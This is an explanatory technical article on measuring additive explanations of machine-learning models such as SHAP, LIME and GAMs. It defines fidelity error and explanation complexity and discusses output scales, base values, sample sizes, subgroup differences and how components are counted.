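# Fidelity error and explanation complexity: measuring additive explanations of machine-learning models

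## What an additive explanation is and what the two measures say

An additive explanation explains a machine-learning model's output for one input by writing it as a sum of contributions. People use such explanations when a model is too big to read, such as a neural network or an average over several hundred decision trees, but they need to know why it produced a particular output. Two measures help judge the sum. Fidelity error is the average size of the gap between the sum and the model's output. Explanation complexity is the average number of nonzero contributions in the sum.

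Suppose a lender's model scores loan applicants in points. The average score is 640, and one applicant gets 585. An additive explanation of her score might start at 640, add 20 for her income, then subtract 45 for her debt and 30 for her credit history. The total is 585, and she learns that debt lowered her score the most.

In the usual notation, the lender's trained model is the explained model, $f$, and its output for this applicant, $x$, is $f(x) = 585$. The 640 is the base value, $\phi_0$, which belongs to no feature and is the same for every applicant. The other three terms are the components, $\phi_1(x)$, $\phi_2(x)$ and $\phi_3(x)$, which change with the applicant. A component's sign shows whether its feature raised or lowered the output, which a list of the features that mattered would not show. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (Koriche, Lagniez and Tran, 2026) gives the example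 of a model that sets a personal interest rate of 8%. The base value is zero, a low debt ratio contributes −3 percentage points, and a short credit history contributes +11.

A component can also belong to an interaction, a concept or a group of features. An interaction is a part of $f$ that depends on several features jointly and that no sum of one-feature functions can reproduce, such as a penalty for debt that applies only at low incomes. A concept is a property of the input that people recognise, like the presence of wheels in a photograph. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a procedure for explaining loan denials that groups features. It merges several measures of credit history into one factor, and it starts from the score of an approved reference applicant rather than from the average, as in the example above. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation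 Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) takes this procedure as its case study and describes the legal rule behind it. A US creditor who turns down an applicant must send a notice with the "principal reasons", and those reasons must accurately describe the factors the creditor actually considered or scored.

Where the contributions come from makes a large difference to what the sum can tell anyone. In a post-hoc attribution, a separate method computes them after training and treats $f$ as given. In an architecture-level explanation, the model itself adds them up to produce its output. The classic case is the generalised additive model, or GAM, which Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025), in *Additive Models Explained*, write as

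$$f(x) = \beta_0 + \beta_1 f_1(x_1) + \beta_2 f_2(x_2) + \cdots + \beta_k f_k(x_k),$$

where each $f_i$ is a function of one feature. If the lender used a GAM, the contributions of income, debt and credit history would be intermediate results on the way to the score, and anyone could read them off. Neural networks can have the same property: *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) describes "self-attributing" networks, whose predictions are sums of contributions from subsets of the features. Liu and Hiabu (2026), in *Beyond Additive Decompositions*, observe that post-hoc methods and models like the GAM, for all their differences, lean on the same additive form. That is why one pair of measures can apply to both. The gap between sum and output means something different in each case, though. For a post-hoc attribution its size is an open empirical question. For a GAM it should be zero up to rounding, and if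 it isn't, somebody has probably compared the sum with the wrong output, for instance with the yes-or-no decision that the lender derives from the score.

Lundberg and Lee's *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) introduced SHAP, one of two common post-hoc methods. SHAP uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint payoff, to divide the difference between $f(x)$ and the model's average output (the base value) among the features. When the computation is exact, the base value and the features' contributions add up to $f(x)$.

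*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which runs the model on many altered copies of the input and fits a small linear model to the outputs, giving more weight to the copies nearest the original. The terms of the linear model are the contributions, and they need not add up to $f(x)$.

### The two measures

Let $p$ be the distribution of the inputs that people want explained, and let $m$ be the number of components available. Then

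$$\text{fidelity error} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\left[\,\Big|\,f(x) - \phi_0 - \sum_{i=1}^{m} \phi_i(x)\Big|\,\right]$$

$$\text{explanation complexity} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\Big[\,\#\{\,i : \phi_i(x) \neq 0\,\}\,\Big]$$

Both expectations are taken over the inputs. For a finite list of applicants, the fidelity error is the plain average of the gaps, and the explanation complexity is the plain average of the counts. Suppose a second applicant scores 700, and the explanation consists of only the base value of 640 plus 50 for income. The sum is 690, so the gap is 10 points, and the count is 1. The first applicant had a gap of 0 and a count of 3, so over the two applicants the fidelity error is 5 points and the explanation complexity is 2.

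Fidelity error is measured in the units of the model's output. It uses absolute values so that a sum that is 10 points too high for one applicant does not cancel a sum that is 10 points too low for another. Explanation complexity has no units and does not count the base value.

Neither expectation depends on real outcomes. Fidelity error compares the explanation with the model, not with whether the applicants repaid, so an explanation can match a very inaccurate model exactly. Both expectations also cover only applicants as they are, not altered versions of them. If an applicant's income rose by a tenth, the model's score would change, but fidelity error doesn't measure whether the explanation would let her predict the change.

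The best possible value for both fidelity error and complexity is zero. An explanation with no components predicts $\phi_0$ for every input, so both measures can be zero only when the model $f$ gives every input the same output. For any other model, the ideal is zero fidelity error with as few components as possible, and that minimum depends on $f$ and on what counts as a component.

A reader needs both numbers because either one alone is easy to make perfect. An explanation with no components has zero complexity, but its fidelity error is the average distance between applicants' scores and 640. A sum with a line for each of 300 features may match every score exactly but be useless to the applicant. Ribeiro and colleagues made this point about linear models, which people often assume are inherently readable. They argued that no user can be expected to understand a prediction when hundreds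 or thousands of features contribute significantly to it, even if every weight is shown. *A constraints-based approach to fully interpretable neural networks for detecting learner behaviors* (2025) relays the practical argument that people won't use an explanation they can't follow, and may be misled if they use one that doesn't match the model. The number of components is only a crude measure of whether people can follow an explanation.

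### Where the pair comes from

The idea of scoring an explanation on these two axes at once goes back at least to the LIME paper. For each input $x$, LIME looks for the explanation

$$\xi(x) = \underset{g \in G}{\arg\min}\;\; \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g).$$

Here $g$ is a candidate explanation from some class $G$ of simple models. The function $\pi_x$ weights each altered input by how close it is to $x$, and the loss $\mathcal{L}$ measures how unfaithfully $g$ reproduces $f$ under those weights. $\Omega(g)$ measures how complicated $g$ is. For a decision tree this might be the depth, and for a linear model Ribeiro and colleagues suggest the number of non-zero weights. In their text experiments, they turned the penalty into a hard limit by making $\Omega$ infinite for any explanation that uses more than $K$ words. Such a limit is a component budget, usually written $k$.

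The formula's inventors said that it would work with other losses and other complexity measures, and *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (2026) restates it without fixing either one. In that version, an explanation of $f$ on some region of inputs is a model whose error there is close to the smallest achievable and whose complexity stays under a threshold. The two measures defined above use the absolute gap at $x$ as the error and the number of non-zero components as the complexity, each averaged over the inputs. This combination has no standard citation and is best treated as one instance of the LIME scheme.

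LIME minimises its objective separately for each input to build an explanation, whereas the pair of measures is for grading existing explanations, whatever method built them. LIME also squares the gaps and measures them at altered inputs around $x$. The average gap over those altered inputs is the neighbourhood error, a different quantity from the gap at $x$ itself. A linear model can approximate $f$ well on average around an applicant but miss her score, or match her score exactly but be wrong everywhere nearby.

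Koriche and colleagues keep the two apart explicitly. Writing the explanation as a weight vector $w$, they minimise the neighbourhood error subject to two constraints:

$$w \cdot x = f(x) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \|w\|_0 \leq k,$$

where $\|w\|_0$ is the number of non-zero weights. The equation on the left is anchoring, the requirement that an explanation reproduce $f(x)$ exactly at the explained input. In terms of the pair, anchoring fixes the fidelity error at zero and the budget caps the complexity at $k$ before the optimisation has even started. What remains to minimise is something the pair does not measure.

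The closest published measure to fidelity error is the "attribution error" in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026). The paper calls an additive explanation an attribution model, $f_\varphi(x) = b + \sum_i \varphi_i(x)$, and defines attribution error as the root mean squared gap between $f$ and $f_\varphi$ over inputs drawn from $p$. It differs from fidelity error only in squaring the gaps before averaging and taking the root afterwards, which gives large gaps more weight. For example, four gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 9 points have a mean of 3 and a root mean square of about 4.6. The root mean square is never smaller than the mean absolute gap, so any upper bound the paper proves on attribution error also holds for fidelity error.

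One of their bounds is useful for seeing where a gap can come from. Concept methods typically rebuild the model's internal representation out of a limited set of concepts, and then attribute the output of the rebuilt model, $f_A$, instead of the original's. By the triangle inequality,

$$\mathrm{RMSE}(f, f_\varphi) \;\leq\; \mathrm{RMSE}(f, f_A) + \mathrm{RMSE}(f_A, f_\varphi).$$

The first term on the right is the error from explaining a stand-in instead of $f$, and the second is the amount by which the contributions fail to add up to the stand-in's output. The team tested this on ResNet-50, an image classifier, with five ways of extracting concepts. For the four that rebuild the representation by an affine map (a linear map plus a constant), the second term was zero up to floating-point error, so the whole attribution error came from the rebuilding. Contributions can therefore add up exactly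 to the stand-in's output and still not match the output of $f$.

### Words with several meanings

Other papers use these terms for other quantities. In *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) surveyed the formulas behind such terms and found that papers use one word for different quantities and different words for the same quantity.

The least troublesome terms are the four that describe a sum exactly matching the model's output. Lundberg and Lee call this property "local accuracy". *A k-additive Choquet integral-based approach to approximate the SHAP values* (2022) treats "efficiency" as a synonym, and *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) says game theorists call it "additivity". Integrated Gradients is a method for neural networks that accumulates gradients between a baseline input and $x$. Its literature usually uses the term "completeness", which means that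 the contributions must sum to the model's output minus its output at the baseline, as *Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto?* (2025) explains. The base value differs between these traditions, but all four terms mean that the gap is zero at the explained input. If a method has this property at every input, its fidelity error is zero.

Completeness also has a second meaning. Kůr and colleagues distinguish attribution completeness, the property just described, from model completeness, which means that a set of concepts retains enough information for some function, of any form, to recover the model's outputs. Shanklin and colleagues note that some authors use both "completeness" and "fidelity" as synonyms for faithfulness.

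Faithfulness is the broadest of these terms. An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects the model's behaviour on a particular input, which can be defined precisely in many ways. Shanklin and colleagues rewrote eight published criteria in a common form and showed that three of the best known can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Each of the eight compares the model's output at $x$ with its output at some changed input, or at least uses the changed input. Fidelity error only checks arithmetic at $x$, without using a changed input, so a low value does not show that an explanation is faithful in the broad sense.

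"Fidelity" alone is even more ambiguous, because papers differ on whether a high value is good. *Shapley in Context* (2026) defines it as the change in the prediction after removing the most important features, so a high value is good. In *EXPLAINREDUCE*, a method for condensing many local explanations into a few, Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki (2025) define it as an average loss, so a low value is good. The exact phrase "fidelity error" also has more than one meaning. Koriche and colleagues use it for a squared neighbourhood error, and Kůr and colleagues use it for the distance between $f$ and the stand-in $f_A$. From here on, "fidelity error" means only the average absolute gap at the explained inputs. A published fidelity figure is comparable with it only if computed with the same formula.

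"Complexity" also has several meanings. Some papers measure the size of an explanation by something other than the number of non-zero components. *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations* (2020), for example, uses the entropy of the contributions' shares. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) uses the word as in algorithmic information theory, where it means roughly the length of the shortest program that computes the explanation. Most confusingly, it can refer to the computing time needed to produce an explanation, which has nothing to do with how many components the explanation contains. Bassan and colleagues study complexity in this last sense. They show that exact Shapley values for a GAM built from splines, which are smooth piecewise polynomial curves, take polynomial time if the model outputs a number and the features are assumed independent. If the model puts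 the same sum through a threshold and outputs a class, the problem becomes #P-complete, which places it among counting problems with no known efficient algorithm, even though the curves are the same.

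## Measuring fidelity error: output scale, base value, inputs and sample size

Fidelity error is an average over all the inputs that people want explained, but an evaluator can only estimate it from a finite list, $x_1, \dots, x_n$. The estimate is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} |r_j|, \qquad r_j = f(x_j) - \phi_0 - \sum_{i=1}^{m} \phi_i(x_j),$$

where $r_j$ is the residual, the signed gap for input $x_j$. The work has six steps: fix the output scale, fix the base value, choose the inputs, compute a residual for each, average the absolute residuals, and report how uncertain the average is. The arithmetic is trivial, but a slip in an early step can produce a large error that has nothing to do with the explanation. Fortunately, the residuals often show which slip it was.

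### The output scale

Many classifiers compute a number on one scale and report it on another. Suppose the lender has a second model, which predicts the probability $p$ that an applicant will default. Such a model often computes the log-odds, $z = \ln(p/(1-p))$, which can be any real number, and then converts $z$ to a probability with the logistic function, $1/(1+e^{-z})$. The contributions in an additive explanation of this model may sum to its output only when that output is expressed in log-odds.

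Suppose the base value is −2 and, for one applicant, debt contributes +2, credit history +1.5 and income −0.5, for a total of 1.0. If the model's log-odds are also 1.0, the explanation is exact. But the model outputs a probability of 0.731, and comparing the total with that probability gives a gap of 0.269.

The correct procedure is to add the four terms in log-odds and convert only the total, which gives a probability of 0.731 and a gap of zero. If the logistic function is applied to each term separately, the results are 0.119, 0.881, 0.818 and 0.378, which add up to about 2.2, an impossible probability. Debt's effect on the probability also depends on when it is added. It raises the probability by 0.381 (from 0.119 to 0.5) if it comes right after the base value, but by 0.462 (from 0.269 to 0.731) if it comes last.

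The output scale is easy to get wrong because software defaults differ. According to the SHAP library's documentation, its explainer for tree models gives contributions in log-odds by default for a classifier from XGBoost, a popular tree-ensemble library, but in probabilities for a random forest from scikit-learn. For models that work in log-odds, the explainer can also compute contributions that add up on the probability scale, but these differ from the log-odds contributions and require a background dataset. Regression models can have the same problem because a model of a skewed quantity may work in logarithms, according to the *SHAP reference* for DataRobot, a commercial machine-learning platform.

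The explanation's terms add up in log-odds, so a residual on that scale checks the sum directly. The lender acts on probabilities, though. A log-odds residual of 0.1 shifts a probability of 0.5 by about 0.025 but a probability of 0.01 by only about 0.001, so an average in log-odds gives a lot of weight to errors that hardly change the prediction. The best compromise is probably to check the sum in log-odds and then report the error of the converted total in probability, as long as the report names the scale.

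The output also has to come from the original model, not a stand-in. In the image-classifier experiments of Kůr and colleagues, the root-mean-square gap was about 6 when measured against the original network's scores, but would have been below 0.00002 if measured against the stand-in's output.

### The base value

Leaving out the base value adds the same amount, $\phi_0$, to every residual. Nanduri, Hussain and Bui (2026), in *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework*, trained a neural network to detect power-system faults from three currents and three voltages, and published SHAP explanations for two inputs. For the input that the network classified correctly, the contributions are −0.13, −0.13, −0.12, −0.09, +0.05 and −0.03, which add up to −0.45. The network's output was 0, so the gap is 0.45 without the base value. Adding the base value, 0.445, reduces the gap to 0.005. Rounding is more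 than enough to explain that difference, since six numbers rounded to two decimals can be off by a total of 0.03.

For the input that the network got wrong, the contributions are different (one voltage now raises the output by 0.11), but they also add up to −0.45. Leaving out the base value would shift this total by the same 0.445. Residuals with a large mean and almost no spread are the typical sign of a missing base value.

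A base value can also be slightly wrong, usually because someone recomputed it. Take two applicants with default probabilities of 0.5 and 0.9. Their average probability is 0.7, which is 0.85 in log-odds, but the average of their log-odds is 1.10. Using the wrong one as the base value shifts every residual by 0.25. Copying the value that the software stored with the explanation, which SHAP calls `expected_value`, and checking its scale is safer. For example, a chart in DataRobot's interface shows the base value on the prediction scale, so users have to convert it before adding the contributions.

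The correlation between totals and outputs can't reveal a constant error, because adding the same amount to every total leaves the correlation unchanged. Subtracting the mean residual from every residual would also hide the error, and the result would describe a different explanation from the one the applicant received.

### The inputs

The average fidelity error should cover the inputs for which people will receive explanations. If the lender explains only denials, the average should cover denied applicants, because a method can have low error on the easy approvals and high error near the threshold. Subhash and colleagues include this choice in their general formula for fidelity, which sums a loss over a set of "inputs of interest".

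Whether a method needs to be tested on new inputs depends on how it produces explanations. SHAP and LIME can compute a fresh explanation for any input, so the sample mainly needs to resemble future cases. A method that reuses stored explanations needs to be tested on held-out inputs, which played no part in building those explanations. Seppäläinen and colleagues give each new input the explanation of a similar training input. On a census dataset, their full sets of local explanations matched the model better than a single linear model did on the training inputs, but worse on held-out ones.

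SHAP uses a background dataset to represent "missing" features when it computes the contributions. This dataset is separate from the sample of inputs over which the fidelity error is averaged. SHAP's documentation suggests 100 to 1,000 background rows, but that recommendation doesn't apply to the number of inputs to score.

### The residuals

Once the scale, base value and inputs are settled, the error for each row is the difference between the model's output and the sum of the base value and contributions. The contributions need to be unrounded, because rounding limits how small the measured error can be. The SHAP tree explainer has a built-in check that the contributions add up to the model's output, but it currently works only on the raw scale (log-odds, for many classifiers), so it can't detect a mistake in a later conversion to probabilities.

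Several mistakes leave a recognisable pattern when the explanation itself is exact:

| Mistake | Pattern |
|---|---|
| Total in log-odds, output in probability | A plot of output against total is S-shaped, and some totals lie outside 0 to 1 |
| Base value missing or wrong | Every residual is the same nonzero number |
| Contributions for the other of two classes | The total is one minus the output |
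| Rows in different orders | The residuals average zero, but many individual gaps are large |
| Model caps its output | The residual is zero except where the output is at the cap |

A model may cap its predictions, for example by replacing negative values with zero. DataRobot also lists offsets, which are known terms that the model adds before the final conversion, and exposures, which are factors that it applies afterwards, such as the length of an insurance contract. An evaluator has to apply the same operations to the total before subtracting.

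### Absolute, squared and normalised errors

Many papers instead report the root-mean-square error, which gives large gaps more weight. Having both is useful because a root-mean-square error far above the mean absolute error shows that a few inputs account for most of the error. For example, if an explanation is exact for 99 inputs and off by 1 for the hundredth, the mean absolute error is 0.01 and the root-mean-square error is 0.1. If it is off by 0.01 for all 100 inputs, both are 0.01. The mean square without the root is harder to interpret because it is in squared units and makes gaps below 1 look smaller than they are. A constant gap of 0.05 gives a mean square of 0.0025.

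For class probabilities, Seppäläinen and colleagues use the squared Hellinger distance, which compares the square roots of the probabilities. With two classes, a change from 1% to 2% counts about 17 times as much as a change from 50% to 51%. This weighting makes sense if rare outcomes matter, as in fraud detection, but the resulting errors can't be compared with errors measured as absolute differences in probability.

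None of the unnormalised errors allows a comparison between models with different outputs. A gap of 5 points is small if scores typically differ by 60 points and large if they differ by 6. The usual remedy is to divide by the spread of the output. For absolute errors, a natural divisor is the error of the base value alone:

$$\text{normalised fidelity error} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,|f(x) - \phi_0 - \sum_i \phi_i(x)|}{\mathbb{E}\,|f(x) - \phi_0|}.$$

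Dividing the fidelity error by the error of the base value alone gives a ratio that is 1 for an explanation with no components and 0 for an exact one. The two applicants' scores of 585 and 700 are 55 and 60 points from the base value of 640, or 57.5 on average, so a fidelity error of 5 points gives a ratio of about 0.09. The ratio depends on the inputs as well as on the gaps between the explanation and the model's output. Among denied applicants only, the scores would probably be closer together, and the same gaps might give a higher ratio.

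The version with squares is

$$1 - \frac{\text{mean squared residual}}{\text{variance of } f(x)},$$

where a high value is good. Nanduri and colleagues score SHAP with this formula. For fault detection, they report 1.000 for the neural network and 0.985 for a random forest. For predicting the energy use of buildings, the figures are 0.998 and 0.999. These numbers look closer together than they are. Subtracting the score from 1 and taking the square root gives the root-mean-square gap as a share of the output's standard deviation. That is about 3% for a score of 0.999 but 12% for 0.985.

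The paper attributes the fault-detection forest's lower score to the difficulty of approximating a tree ensemble. This is doubtful, because the forest in the energy task scores higher than the other model there, and SHAP includes an exact algorithm for tree ensembles. A 12% gap would be a good reason to check the settings first, starting with the output scale and whether the software ran an approximation.

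### Error at the input and error around it

Fidelity error at $x$ and error in the neighbourhood around it need separate calculations. Seppäläinen and colleagues report both, using the same loss function. Their "fidelity" measures the loss of a local explanation at its own input, and their "instability" measures its loss at that input's five nearest neighbours in the data.

A neighbourhood can be so wide that samples from it almost never include $x$. Koriche and colleagues use binary features and flip each one independently, with a probability that depends on a locality setting $\sigma$. At $\sigma = 2$ that probability is about 12%, so with 100 features a sampled copy differs from $x$ in 12 features on average, and only about three copies in a million are identical to $x$. The neighbourhood error would therefore barely change if the explanation were completely wrong at $x$.

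The two errors can also favour different methods. In the same team's experiments, LIME did not reproduce $f(x)$ but sometimes had a lower neighbourhood error than the team's own explanations, which must match $f(x)$ exactly. The team attributes this advantage to LIME not having to match $f(x)$.

Nanduri and colleagues use "fidelity" for both kinds of error in a single study. SHAP gets the variance formula above, applied to the explained inputs. LIME gets a local $R^2$,

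$$1 - \frac{\text{weighted mean squared gap between LIME's linear model and } f}{\text{weighted mean squared gap between } f \text{ and its local average}},$$

where both means run over the altered copies of the input, with LIME's usual weights. The study computes this for each test input and averages the results. It gives numbers only for SHAP. About LIME it says that the method works well for fault detection and poorly for energy use, where the relationship is very non-linear.

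Even with a number for LIME, these scores could not be used to rank the two methods, because their formulas divide by different spreads. Suppose the model's output has a standard deviation of 1 across all buildings but only 0.1 among altered copies of one building, and both methods have a root-mean-square gap of 0.05. SHAP's score would be $1 - 0.05^2/1^2 = 0.9975$, and LIME's would be $1 - 0.05^2/0.1^2 = 0.75$. In a region where the model's output is almost flat, LIME could be accurate to a thousandth and still score close to zero.

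The numerators also differ, since one measures whether a sum matches $f(x)$ and the other whether a linear model predicts the outputs for altered copies of $x$. A fair comparison of fidelity error applies one formula to both methods' totals, taken at the same inputs and on the same scale.

### How many inputs are enough

An average over a sample has an error of its own. Hoeffding's inequality bounds it without any assumption about how the gaps are distributed, as long as they stay within a known range. If the absolute residuals lie between 0 and 1 and the inputs are independent draws from $p$, then

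$$\Pr\big(\,|\text{estimate} - \text{fidelity error}| \geq \varepsilon\,\big) \;\leq\; 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

Setting the right-hand side to $\delta$ and solving for $n$ gives

$$n \;\geq\; \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

An accuracy of $\varepsilon = 0.01$ with 95% confidence ($\delta = 0.05$) requires $n = 3.689/0.0002$, or about 18,400 inputs. Halving $\varepsilon$ requires four times as many inputs. The number required doesn't depend on the number of features. For residuals with a range of 500 points, the same 18,400 inputs give an accuracy of 5 points. Residuals in log-odds may have no upper limit, in which case the inequality doesn't apply.

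This is a worst-case number, and the usual standard error suggests a much smaller one. If the absolute residuals have a standard deviation of $s$, an approximate 95% interval is the mean plus or minus $1.96\,s/\sqrt{n}$. With $s = 0.05$, estimating the mean to within 0.01 takes only 97 inputs. Even with $s = 0.5$, the largest possible for values between 0 and 1, it takes about 9,600.

The saving can be large. Nanduri and colleagues use 5,000 altered copies for each LIME explanation, so 18,400 explanations would need 92 million model outputs, while 97 would need 485,000.

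The standard error can mislead because it relies on the sample to show how much the residuals vary. Suppose an explanation is exact for 98% of inputs and off by 1 for the rest, so that its fidelity error is 0.02. About 13% of random samples of 100 inputs contain none of the bad cases. In those samples, the estimate and the standard error are both 0, so the interval excludes the true value. For most purposes, a few thousand inputs and a standard error are a sensible choice. Hoeffding's number is for cases where somebody needs a guarantee. If the lender only wants to know about last year's 5,000 denials, it can score all of them and have no sampling error.

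Both calculations assume that the evaluator chose the explanation method before looking at the sample. Picking the best of ten methods on the same inputs makes that method look better than it is. Replacing $\delta$ with $\delta/10$ makes the guarantee cover all ten estimates at once, and raises the required sample size from 18,400 to about 30,000.

Koriche and colleagues face an extreme version of this problem, because their algorithm uses the sample to search through every possible explanation with at most $k$ components. With $k = 5$, 100 features, an accuracy of 0.1 and 95% confidence, their bound requires about 2.9 million altered copies. For one fixed explanation at that accuracy, Hoeffding's inequality gives 185 copies if the loss lies between 0 and 1. Their loss can be as high as 9, which raises the number to about 15,000. Most of the remaining difference comes from covering all the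 candidate explanations. Koriche and colleagues call their bound conservative and find that far fewer copies suffice in practice.

### Large errors and subgroups

Some applicants' explanations can be badly wrong even when the mean gap is small, so it helps to report a high quantile as well. If the mean gap is 3 points and the 95th percentile is 40, one applicant in twenty gets an explanation that misses her score by at least 40 points. A small sample is enough for a rough upper limit on a high quantile. The chance that the gaps for $n$ random inputs all fall below the 99th percentile is $0.99^n$, which drops below 5% at $n = 299$. The largest gap among 299 random inputs is therefore, with 95% confidence, at least as large as the 99th percentile.

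Averages for subgroups matter for a similar reason. If explanations are off by 2 points for 98% of applicants and by 20 points for the other 2%, the overall mean error is only 2.36 points. Subhash and colleagues call equal explanation quality across groups "homogeneity".

There is good evidence that explanations are often less faithful to the model for some groups of people than for others. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, trained neural networks and logistic regressions on four datasets and measured how often the explanation and the model predicted the same class. The largest gap came from LIME explanations of a neural network that predicts whether US law students will pass the bar exam, where agreement for the racial group with the lowest agreement was 21.4 percentage points below the average. That figure is imprecise, with a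 standard deviation of 4.4 points over five repetitions, but it is far too large to be noise. In other cases the gap was as small as 0.1 points, and the group with the lowest agreement was not always the smallest group.

SHAP had no fidelity gaps between groups when it used every feature, because its total then matches the model's output for everyone. Gaps appeared when SHAP used fewer features, and LIME's gaps also tended to grow. Limiting the number of features in an explanation can therefore reduce fidelity more for some groups than for others.

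In *Fairness via Explanation Quality*, Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) tested six methods on three datasets and found SHAP among the methods more prone to group differences. This is consistent with the zero gaps because, for neural networks, they measured fidelity by adding noise to the supposedly unimportant features and recording how much the output changed. Explanations can match the output at $x$ for every group and still identify the important features better for some groups than for others. They found such differences more likely when the model was complex and non-linear.

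Signed averages for each group are worth reporting too, even though positive and negative residuals cancel in them. For a neural network that predicts income, Balagopalan and colleagues found that LIME's agreement with the model differed by 20.6 percentage points between men and women, while the mean signed error differed by only 0.8. An auditor who looked only at signed errors would have missed most of the problem. But the same paper proves that signed errors determine something absolute errors don't. Write $T(x)$ for the explanation's total, so that $T(x) = f(x) - r(x)$. Averaging over groups $A$ and $B$ and subtracting gives

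$$\bar T_A - \bar T_B = (\bar f_A - \bar f_B) - (\bar r_A - \bar r_B).$$

If the mean residuals differ between the two groups, the explanations give the wrong difference between the groups' average predictions. Suppose a model's approval probabilities average 0.70 for men and 0.60 for women, but the explanations' totals average 0.68 and 0.64. Anyone who judged the model by its explanations would see a difference of 0.04 instead of 0.10.

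The team also simulated law-school admissions and found that less fair explanations led to worse decisions about members of disadvantaged groups, although real admissions officers may behave differently. When the team retrained LIME's linear models with extra weight on the examples those models had misclassified, the gaps for neural networks shrank on three of the four datasets but did not disappear.

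Measuring the average fidelity error for a subgroup requires enough inputs from that group. A group that makes up 2% of applicants contributes only about 20 people to a random sample of 1,000. Drawing a separate sample from each group works better. The overall fidelity error is then the average of the group errors, weighted by each group's real share of applicants.

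## Counting components, and whether fewer of them help people

Explanation complexity is the number of components in an explanation. Counting them requires agreement on what one component is and on how small a contribution must be to count as zero. If two people define a component differently, one can count 3 and the other 17 in the same explanation.

### The unit

Most models can't take a word such as "nurse" as an input, so data scientists turn categories into numbers. A common method is one-hot encoding, which gives each category its own column. A nurse has a 1 in the nurse column and a 0 in every other occupation's column. In the dataset used by *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026), this turns 12 features into 106 columns, and an explanation based on those columns would give occupation alone 15 contributions. The paper avoids this by encoding the categories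 inside the model's pipeline, so that SHAP and LIME work with only the 12 original features.

Of those 15 contributions, the 14 for occupations the applicant doesn't have are usually nonzero with SHAP. Suppose a linear model adds 10 points for teachers, and 5% of the people in the background data are teachers. The teacher column adds 0.5 points to the average person's score and nothing to a nurse's, so its SHAP contribution to the nurse's score is −0.5. Every other occupation with a nonzero weight contributes in the same way. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) has a simpler example, in which smoker=yes and smoker=no are separate columns for a single fact.

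The 15 contributions can be added up and reported as a single contribution for "occupation". This leaves the fidelity error unchanged, because the overall sum is the same. But the total can differ from the Shapley value of the original feature when the model contains interactions. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) calls it a "common misconception" that the two are equal.

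For example, suppose SHAP compares a nurse who has high debt with a teacher who has low debt. The model subtracts 9 points if debt is high, the teacher column is 0 and the nurse column is 1. The penalty appears only once all three columns take the nurse's values, so each column gets −3. Adding the two occupation columns gives −6 for occupation and −3 for debt. If SHAP instead treats occupation as a single unit, the penalty is split equally between occupation and debt, and each gets −4.5. Both explanations have two components, but they would give the applicant different ideas of what hurt her score most. *groupShapley* (2021) computes the grouped version directly, and *Accurate Shapley Values for explaining tree-based models* (2021) proves that grouping the encoded columns recovers the original feature's value.

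Numerical features raise a similar question. Age can be one feature or five ranges with a column each. Ranges also limit how well an explanation can match the model. With three ranges that hold roughly equal numbers of people, *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* puts everyone from 44 to 90 in one range and treats them all as 67. A method that is given only the range has to give a 45-year-old and an 89-year-old the same total if their other data are identical, even if the model scores them differently.

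An interaction counts as one component, but an applicant has to think about at least two features to follow it, so three interactions can involve six features. Concepts have the opposite effect, because a single concept such as "wheels" can stand for thousands of pixels. A low count may therefore come from the choice of units rather than the explanation method. For this reason, Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez (2020), in *On quantitative aspects of model interpretability*, recommend evaluating the units separately from the method.

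They also give an example of how changing the units can mislead. They trained a decision tree to predict which of 12 copyists had written a passage of a medieval Bible, using ten features of the handwriting, and explained its predictions with LIME. Then they overwrote three randomly chosen features with a meaningless value. LIME's average local $R^2$ rose from 0.13 to 0.39. Yet in the explanation they inspected, the overwritten features included one that the tree relied on, and some contributions appeared to have the wrong sign.

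The raw feature is usually the best unit to count in an explanation for a loan applicant, because she knows her income and occupation but is unlikely to know what a one-hot column is. Including the base value would add 1 to every count, which matters only when comparing figures from papers that differ on whether to include it.

### The zero threshold

Computed contributions are rarely exactly zero. Rounding error alone can leave a value of 0.000000001 for a feature that the model ignores. An evaluator therefore picks a threshold, $\tau$, and treats any component with $|\phi_i(x)| < \tau$ as zero. (LIME can sidestep this with a component budget, which leaves everything outside the budget at exactly zero.)

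Dropping small components changes the sum, and it is easy to bound by how much. Let $D$ be the set of dropped components and $r$ the residual before dropping them. The new residual is

$$r' = f(x) - \phi_0 - \sum_{i \notin D} \phi_i(x) = r + \sum_{i \in D} \phi_i(x),$$

and by the triangle inequality

$$|r'| \;\leq\; |r| + \sum_{i \in D} |\phi_i(x)| \;\leq\; |r| + \tau\,|D|.$$

So the error at an input rises by at most $\tau$ times the number of components dropped. Averaged over inputs, the fidelity error rises by at most $\tau$ times the average number dropped.

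Dropping contributions below a small threshold can still cause a large error if there are many features. If 290 of 300 contributions are below 0.1 points in absolute value, dropping them could shift the total by up to 29 points. In practice, positive and negative contributions mostly cancel, so the shift is much smaller. If the explanation was exact before, the new gap between its total and the model's output equals the absolute value of the dropped contributions' sum.

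The fidelity error has to be calculated from the shortened sum. Otherwise the evaluator pairs the shortened explanation's low component count with the full explanation's low error. A lender that wants to keep the total exact can combine the small contributions into one line called "all other features", but this adds a component that gives the applicant little information.

Some measures use a relative threshold instead. *DocXEval* (2026), a benchmark for models that process documents, counts the groups of features whose normalised contribution exceeds a threshold, then divides by the number of groups. A relative threshold works on any output scale. The division is less helpful, because 8 groups above the threshold score 0.08 if there are 100 groups and 0.8 if there are 10, although the reader has eight lines to read in both cases.

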